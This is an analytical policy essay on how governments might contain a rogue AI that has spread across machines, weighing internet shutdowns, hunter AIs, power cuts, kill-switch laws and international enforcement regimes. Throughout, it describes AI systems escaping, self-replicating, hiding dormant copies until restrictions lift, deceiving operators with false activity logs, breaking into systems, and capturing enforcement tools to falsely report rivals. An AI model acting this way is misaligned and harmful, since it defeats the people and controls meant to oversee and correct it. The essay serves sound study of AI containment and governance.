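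Even a complete internet shutdown would not stop a copy of the AI that was already running on its own machine. People would still have to find and remove each copy, and they would have to organize the search without the internet.

### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's last option is to release AI programs that spread from machine to machine as the rogue does. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin," would use up the computing power on every machine it reached, leaving less for the rogue but also less for the machines' owners. The other kind, a "hunter/killer AI," would look for copies of the rogue and delete them.

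The hunter AI and the rogue AI would both need to be good at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks developers could probably build a hunter with this skill, since by then somebody would already have built a rogue AI that had it. The hunter could also have whole data centers to itself, while the rogue might have to gather computing power from scattered devices. For these reasons, Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, though they are still only an idea.

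It may be impossible to make a hunter AI both effective and safe. If it has to wait for human approval or stay within narrow limits, a rogue without those limits may beat it. If it can act freely and change its methods, its makers may lose control of it and have two rogue AIs to deal with. A built-in off switch would help them stop the hunter afterward, but the original rogue might find the switch and shut the hunter off first.

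In 2003, somebody released a much simpler hunter program called Welchia. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it used the same Windows flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster. Welchia deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. But its search for new machines produced so much traffic that it clogged several large networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. Unlike Welchia, which followed fixed instructions against a worm that could not respond, a hunter AI would have to make its own decisions against an opponent that could.

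A rogue AI is unlikely to contain a delete command like the one the FBI used against PlugX, so a hunter would have to break into each machine, including machines in countries that would see this as an attack. Releasing the hunter would be a single action, but it would have to succeed on every machine, so containment would still be a weakest-link problem.

### What if a few copies survive?

Suppose a rogue AI has 10,000 copies and a government removes 99 percent of them. If the remaining 100 can spread again and their number doubles every day, there will be 10,000 again within a week. The order of the measures therefore matters. Vermeer suggests that a government could send AI tools first, then restrict the internet, and use nuclear pulses only as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would first cut off computers, networks or power, because AI tools can't do that quickly, and then use the tools to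 remove what was left.

If the hunters start before the government cuts the network, the rogue can keep moving to new machines while they work. If the government cuts the network first, neither the rogue nor the hunters can reach most machines, so people would have to install the hunters by hand or open a few closely watched connections.

The rogue AI might also hide until the restrictions ended. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its files among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news and restarts the AI when governments are lifting the restrictions. The AI might then run very slowly, but it would have information about how the last attempt failed. The surest way to prevent this is to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had already been close to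 existential.

Gruetzemacher also sorts the possible responses by how disruptive they are. The mildest class affects at most one data center, the next restricts networks or many computing sites, and the most severe shuts down power and industry over a wide area, which would probably affect billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. An AI that has spread beyond one data center is unlikely to be in only two or three, so a government may have to go straight from shutting down one building to disrupting a whole country's networks.

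### Cutting power to known data centers

Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, because they don't work worldwide. They would do far less harm, though, and could be enough for an AI that was still in one place.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could cut the power quickly. In its scenario, a medium-sized company licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data center. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the company false activity logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't switch the AI off because it doesn't control the adapted version or the machines.

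Colgan and colleagues rank cutting grid power last among six responses because it is the least precise and most costly. Before resorting to that, people can try to detect the problem, cancel the AI's passwords and connections, have the developer turn off the model, have the data center's operator shut it down, or force network companies to disconnect it. Each step can fail, and a capable AI might cause several of the failures by deceiving the people in charge.

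Cutting grid power might not turn off the machines, since large data centers have generators. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that data centers ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025. Officials would also need to stop the generators or wait for them to run out of fuel.

The law is another obstacle. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. A cooperative operator could switch off the right machines in minutes, but if the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court. Suppose investigators take one day to find the data center, a court takes two days to order a shutdown, and the generators have fuel for two more. The AI would have five days to copy itself elsewhere, and a one-terabyte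 copy takes only 13 minutes to send over a fast connection. So the network connection has to be cut first, and the power can be cut later.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would speed up part of this by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI model. Lawmakers introduced it two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Under the bill, a company that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime.

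The order would go to a company, though, not to whatever machines were running the AI. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the AI system, so the medium-sized company in the example would probably be too small unless the department changed the definition. The developer might be large enough but would have no way to carry out the order. The bill also treats a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, but an order to the developer at that point may be too late.

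In September 2026, the British government rejected a proposal for a last-resort power to shut down AI, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Such a power could still help against an AI in a British data center, but it would not reach one running abroad.

Local measures can stop an AI completely if the authorities know every site where it is running, can get each one shut down, and cut the connections before it copies itself elsewhere. They are most likely to manage this in the first hours or days. After that, they have to find each new site and may have to persuade another government to act.

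### Acting before anyone knows who is responsible

Officials may not know at first that they are dealing with a rogue AI. RAND tested how they might respond in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times in 2025. A total of 50 people, including current and former government officials, played the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

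The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to stop China from making a move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
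- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it against an AI. If officials wrongly blamed China for an AI's attack, they would lose a partner they urgently needed. If China was the attacker and they blamed an AI, they might share their defensive plans with China.

In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories. If the number of copies doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after that week. All four groups wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so widely.

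The players' task was easier than it might be in a real crisis because the exercise's organizers eventually told them who was responsible. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own models were to blame, and if an AI had escaped its developer, there might be nobody to make that discovery. The exercise also had no Chinese side, so it is weak evidence of whether China would have cooperated.

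The players found some measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centers that might have been compromised, strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and the military, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. A government can start all of these within its own borders. Worldwide measures are much harder to justify while the attacker's identity is unknown, because they could harm or provoke uninvolved countries. A government may therefore have to wait longest to use its most far-reaching measures, while the AI keeps spreading.

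### One party, one action, worldwide effect

None of the options is a true best shot.

| Action | Could the United States do it alone? | How far would it reach? | Would it remove the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulses | Physically, but at the risk of nuclear war | About a tenth of the world's land with 150 explosions | Unlikely |
| Shutting down the root servers | Not quite, since three of the 12 operators are abroad | Worldwide after about a day, but mostly affecting people | No |
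| Stopping traffic or cutting cables | No | Most traffic, but not all | No |
| Hunter AI | Perhaps, if somebody built one | Possibly worldwide | Possibly, one machine at a time |
| Cutting off known data centers | Only at home | The chosen sites | Yes, if it is nowhere else |

Software companies may have the closest thing to a worldwide switch. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. One company could perhaps use the same kind of access to send an update that finds and deletes a rogue AI on millions of machines in many countries, without anyone having to break into them.

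A software company's update would still leave large gaps. The CrowdStrike update reached less than 1 percent of Windows computers, and most servers that run large AI models use Linux. The company would first have to know what to look for, and an AI that controlled a machine could block the update. Governments might ban foreign software if they thought its maker could turn off their computers. The update system would also be a valuable target for the AI.

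Vermeer concludes that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and agree with their partners in advance on how to respond to one. With a plan ready, 20 countries could cut off their own infected data centers on the same day, which would do far less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. But the AI could survive in any country that missed a site or refused to act.

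## Who would be the enforcer, and what would that cost everyone else?

The most likely enforcers are the United States and China, alone or together, because they have most of the advanced chips and can reach data centers in other countries. Everyone else would have to accept monitoring they didn't control, and could suffer badly if an enforcer made a mistake. Requiring two or three states to agree before anyone acts would prevent most mistakes without giving each state a veto. Attacking a data center in a country with nuclear weapons would still be dangerous under any voting rule.

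### Four candidates

The simplest candidate is one dominant state. A second is a set of rivals that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A third is a treaty coalition that acts against outsiders, as in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. A fourth is a joint body that controls most advanced chips while its members keep the power to switch them off. A 2026 proposal calls this the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy.

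| | Who decides | What triggers action | Tools | If the target has nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant state | Its leaders | Whatever they see as a threat | Anything it has | It holds back or risks nuclear war |
| MAIM | Any capable rival | A bid for AI dominance | Sabotage, cyberattacks, then strikes on data centers | The main targets do, so attackers start small |
| Treaty coalition | Any member, with review afterward | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence | Sanctions, then cyberattacks, seizures or strikes | The draft makes no exception, so war is possible |
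| Joint body | The body, a minority of members, or one state, depending on the tool | Dangerous AI work outside agreed limits | Loss of access, off-switches, then missile strikes | Members escalate slowly and hope it does the same |

The last three plans mainly aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Catching an AI that has already escaped is a different job, though some of the same tools would help.

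### Could one state be dominant enough?

No state today could override a holdout with a large nuclear arsenal. Some Americans hope that superintelligence would change this. For that to happen, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the AI would have to improve so fast that rivals couldn't catch up or interfere, and neutralize their nuclear weapons.

Rivals who expected this would have a reason to attack first. They might hit data centers and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. If the leading state got through that danger, its AI would have improved extremely quickly, and that is when losing control is most likely. An AI able to defeat every other army could also threaten its owner. Even if the state kept control, whoever commanded the AI would have enormous power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to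 restrain.

Superintelligence may not be decisive, though Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that it would be. CNAS (2026) points out that AI with human-level abilities across the board would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. The report's lead researcher, Jacob Stokes, nevertheless wants American agencies to study extreme ways of keeping China from getting such AI first, including strikes on Chinese data centers. Data centers are already military targets; Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

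For now, a dominant state could enforce containment only on countries much weaker than itself.

### Rivals that sabotage each other

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. But MAIM threatens to wreck a project before anyone finishes it, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to the attacks on Iran's nuclear program. They argue that it doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who wrecked the project, because it has failed either way.

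Their main red line is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their own successors without human researchers. States would say in advance how they might respond, starting with quiet sabotage and using missiles only as a last resort. Over time, they could add inspections and off-switches that they control jointly.

Critics have objected to nearly every part of this. Some say a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Critics also say the red lines are vague. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

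The harder objection is that an enforcer may lack the means to stop a rival. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be good enough to justify starting a war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that AI projects may become much better at resisting sabotage. If so, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and that would be dangerously unstable.

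MAIM also conflicts with containment, and its supporters have not resolved this conflict. Under MAIM, states are supposed to leave their AI projects vulnerable enough for rivals to disrupt. But if foreign hackers can enter a data center, a rogue AI probably can too. A government could secure its networks and leave the buildings exposed to missiles, but that would create the situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about.

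### A coalition that acts against outsiders

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of their agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. All members must agree before the Council can start anything new, even an inspection of a suspicious site. Once the Council orders an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used majority votes instead. Its council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and no member had a veto.

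Under the newer draft, any member with credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions" without a vote. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Except in an emergency, the attacker should try sanctions and diplomacy first. It also has to state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

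At least procedurally, the draft makes it easier to bomb a data center than to inspect one. The Council reviews each action afterward, but if a finding of abuse also takes consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

A nuclear power outside the agreement would have made no promise not to retaliate. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would offer outsiders rewards for joining and cut off their chip supply before escalating. It cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as a good example of how to handle countries that defy such rules. Both cases are discouraging, since North Korea got the bomb and inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium.

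*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also published with the book, accepts that enforcement could lead to war if the target escalated, and argues that saving humanity would justify it. It predicts that few governments would resist, because leaders who understood superintelligence would see building it as suicide. That may be right about superintelligence, but it is less convincing about a weaker rogue AI, which a government might think it could use and control.

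### A joint body with many off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would gather most advanced chips at a few sites under a new international organization. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries began running their coal and steel industries jointly in 1952. A government that broke the rules would lose access to the best AI models first, then to all advanced models, and then to computing power in general.

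Members could also act without the organization. If about 30 percent of them agreed, or six in a body of 20, they could shut down a site remotely. One frightened government couldn't do this alone, but blocking a shutdown would require 15 members to refuse. As a last resort, a single state could fire missiles at a site, which is why the sites would be far from cities.

According to the proposal, such a strike need not lead to nuclear war, partly because Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. This comparison is weak because Russia could absorb those strikes, while a government that thought its survival depended on its chips might be less restrained. The plan also requires the United States and China to hand over control of their most valuable machines, and neither has shown any sign of wanting to.

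### What would help against an AI already at large?

Others can threaten the owner of a superintelligence project, but an escaped AI may be on a server whose owner doesn't know it is there. Threats of sabotage could still influence a government that was deliberately sheltering the AI, but not an unwitting host. Nobody knows whether they would deter the AI itself. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people may be unable to recover an escaped AI.

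The MIRI draft has gaps. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if somebody had already trained a catastrophically dangerous AI, governments would also have to control who ran it, which would take more invasive measures. Their register covers groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, so it would not include a single server with eight H100s. The draft also permits force only against superintelligence, so it might not cover an escaped AI that was very good at hacking but not superintelligent.

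Several pieces would still be useful. Inspectors would know where the large clusters were and could reach each one within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. But an AI can copy itself in minutes, so a site would have to go offline before the inspectors set out. Governments would have people assigned to talk to each other, and permission to act abroad that they would otherwise have to negotiate during the emergency. The joint off-switches would be the most useful, if they worked on the machines in question.

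### When too many parties can act

Possible enforcers may free ride, but one of them may also act when it shouldn't, and this danger grows with the number of parties able to act alone.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Imagine several well-meaning governments deciding whether to attack a data center that may be hosting a rogue AI. Let V be the true value of attacking, and eᵢ the error in government i's estimate. Since one attacker is enough, an attack happens whenever:

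max(V + e₁, …, V + eₙ) > 0

Suppose V is −10, so the attack would do more harm than good, and five governments estimate V with errors of −6, −2, 1, 4 and 12. Four correctly decide against attacking. The fifth estimates V at +2 and attacks. This is the best-shot rule applied to judgment, and the government that most overestimates the attack's value determines the outcome.

If five states can each act, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given scare, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Over ten such scares, it rises to about 92 percent. Both figures would be lower if the false alarms came from a shared source, such as one misleading satellite image, because they would overlap more.

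Rivalry could make false alarms more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that fear of a rival's first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified. If each state's chance of a false alarm rose to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of the five acted wrongly would be 41 percent.

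Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each party should give weight to what the others think. A government about to attack could ask why nobody else has, since the others may have seen the same evidence and drawn a different conclusion. This is good advice in many situations, but it is harder to follow here because the others may agree that an attack is necessary and be hoping that somebody else will bear the burden.

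### What everyone else would pay

How sure should an enforcer be before it acts? Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the harm from leaving a real rogue AI alone, and C the harm from acting on a false alarm. If acting reliably stops the AI, it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is 100. Disconnecting a data center for a day might do harm of 1, so the enforcer should do it if there is even a 1 percent chance that the alarm is real. Bombing the same data center might start a war and do harm of 100, so the enforcer should first be at least 50 percent sure that the alarm is real.

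Now suppose that nine tenths of the harm from a mistaken bombing falls on other countries, and the enforcer ignores it. It counts C as 10 and attacks when it is only 9 percent sure. Ignoring harm to others can therefore make even an honest, well-informed enforcer far too willing to use force.

War is the largest of these harms, but an attack on a commercial data center could also disrupt hospitals, banks and other customers that have nothing to do with the AI. The MIRI draft asks attackers to spare civilians and essential services "wherever practical," subject to the needs of the mission.

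Monitoring would affect people even if nobody attacked anything. Under the MIRI draft, governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. They would also ban research that made AI more capable or cheaper to train, and inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The MIRI team wants anyone who does banned research to risk arrest, even after moving to a country outside the agreement.

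Containing an escaped AI requires less surveillance of researchers but more surveillance of cloud companies' customers. The records from that surveillance would also show a government which companies, journalists and opposition groups used which servers.

Countries with no seat on the Council would also lose some control over their own affairs. Two governments could set limits for them, and nobody could make those two governments obey the same limits. A government could also use the power to switch off any data center for purposes other than containment. For example, it could shut down a foreign competitor's data center during a trade dispute and say that it suspected a rogue AI, and outsiders might be unable to check.

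Scher and colleagues concede that somebody could misuse their system, but argue that doing nothing is riskier. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps ten people or fewer would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious argument for preventing such a monopoly, but it does not show that the enforcement system would be safe, and it is weaker when the danger is an AI that obeys nobody.

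### Is strong enforcement worth the price?

The best-known argument that it might be is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from a 2019 paper. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, unless that civilization is unusually well prepared.

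Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but in a population of billions somebody would, and punishing them afterward would not save the cities they bombed.

The hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a point where devastation is almost certain, unless humanity has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, which is today's, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no authority can solve the most serious global problems, and people want many different things. Bostrom thinks that escaping it would probably take extremely effective policing and global government. He illustrates the policing with a tag that everybody would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit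 constantly. He roughly estimates that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the world is vulnerable, and he acknowledges that such a system could make tyranny easier to establish and harder to escape. But if containment is a weakest-link problem in which one open host could lead to the deaths of billions, very intrusive enforcement might be the lesser evil.

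One objection is that an enforcer could do as much harm as the AI it is meant to contain. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian governments have tended to fall partly because there were freer countries to compare them with. A world government would have no such comparison, so a totalitarian one might last for a very long time. An enforcer that could enter any data center, with no rival able to stop it, would be a step toward world government.

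Another reply is to make failures less damaging. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has argued for speeding up technologies that favor defense, such as secure software and protection against new diseases. If hospitals and power grids could withstand an AI attack, a missed host would be a smaller problem. In public-goods terms, this moves the world from a strict minimum rule toward the weaker-link rule. But building these defenses takes time, and attackers may be ahead in the meantime.

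As long as a dangerous model needs specialized chips, governments can watch a few thousand organizations and leave most people alone, so enforcement doesn't have to begin with cameras around people's necks. The case for strong enforcement is good if one missed host would be catastrophic and there are few enough possible hosts to watch. It is much weaker if an isolated copy could do only limited damage. The choice gets harder as AI gets cheaper, because there are more possible hosts.

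### When the rogue AI is the enforcer's own

The countries best able to act as enforcers also build the most advanced AI, so a dangerous rogue AI would probably come from one of them. One advantage is that the enforcer would have legal authority over the developer.

The government might also want to keep the escape secret, out of embarrassment or for fear that a rival would take advantage. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it, and it had much less to hide. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, the United States could refuse to let anyone inspect an American laboratory, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. Each would still spy on the other, and the draft forbids them to interfere with that spying. But a government that suspected a cover-up and couldn't get an inspection would have few options except sabotage or force.

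The worst case is a rogue AI that runs the enforcement system. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence might put one state in charge of the world, or take charge itself if it escaped human control. A less capable AI could also do great damage if it took over the enforcer's tools. If it monitored chips, it could hide its own machines and falsely report that a rival's data center was infected. If it controlled the off-switches, it could shut down the computers of the people hunting it.

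The more complete the enforcer's control, the more an AI would gain by capturing it. The obvious precautions are to keep the final decision and the keys with people, and to have at least two detection systems from different developers. The Multi-Sovereign strategy also lets states keep their own means of attack outside the central body's control, in case somebody captures that body. This protects against a bad enforcer but brings back the unilateralist's curse, because a single state that misjudges the danger could attack on its own.

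### Do the safeguards bring back the veto?

Any safeguard that makes an enforcer wait for other governments could turn containment back into a weakest-link problem, with the slowest or least willing government deciding the outcome. The risk depends on how many governments have to agree, and to what.

Joint authorization is the usual remedy for false alarms. Take the same five states, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and suppose that each has a 70 percent chance of recognizing a real emergency and voting to act. If their judgments are independent, the results are these:

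| States that must agree | They act on a false alarm | They act in a real emergency | They act in a real emergency if one state always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% | 65% |
| 4 | Under 0.01% | 53% | 24% |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 17% | 0% |

Requiring a second vote provides most of the benefit, since it prevents nine out of ten mistakes and does very little harm in a real emergency, even if one state is sheltering the AI. Requiring unanimity would be far worse. The Multi-Sovereign strategy's 30 percent threshold would mean two votes out of five, which looks about right.

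The calculation is too optimistic, because two close allies that share intelligence would often make the same mistake. The second vote should therefore come from a state with its own sources and preferably different interests. But if that state has to be one particular rival, the rival has a veto. Suppose a council of only the United States and China acted by consensus, and each had the same 70 percent chance of voting to act in a real emergency. The council would act in 49 percent of real emergencies, and never if one of them refused. This may be why the MIRI draft lets members use force without asking the Council.

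Agreed triggers are meant to prevent arguments about what counts as a threat, and they work best if everybody can check them. "A registered model is running at an unregistered site" is a better trigger than "an AI has become dangerous." Even so, somebody has to decide whether the trigger has been met, and a government sheltering an AI will dispute the evidence. Requiring that government to agree on the facts before anyone can act would restore its veto.

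Graduated steps reduce the risk of war and allow a different voting rule for each step. The MIRI draft is a useful model because it lets the head of its technical body tighten some limits immediately in an urgent case, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. For containment, one state might be able to have a suspicious data center disconnected for a day, with a second vote required to extend the order and a third to destroy anything. A false alarm would then usually interrupt service for a day. An enforcer that began with diplomatic protests would give the AI time to escape, so the order of the steps matters.

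Reviewing the enforcer's decision after it acts lets it decide quickly. Such a review may discourage abuse if the state under review has no vote on the verdict, but it can't undo a war. A state whose own laboratory lost control of the AI could also be barred from voting on its own case. Great powers rarely accept such rules. The permanent members of the Security Council can veto most action against themselves, and they insisted on that power when they founded the United Nations.

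A nuclear power that lost its vote would still have its weapons. If five states voted to seize a data center in Russia, Russia could still threaten to retaliate. Using force on a nuclear power's territory therefore depends on that government's consent, whatever the voting rules are. The exception is a tool that the government accepted in advance and can no longer disable, such as chips that stop working when enough other states withhold their permission.
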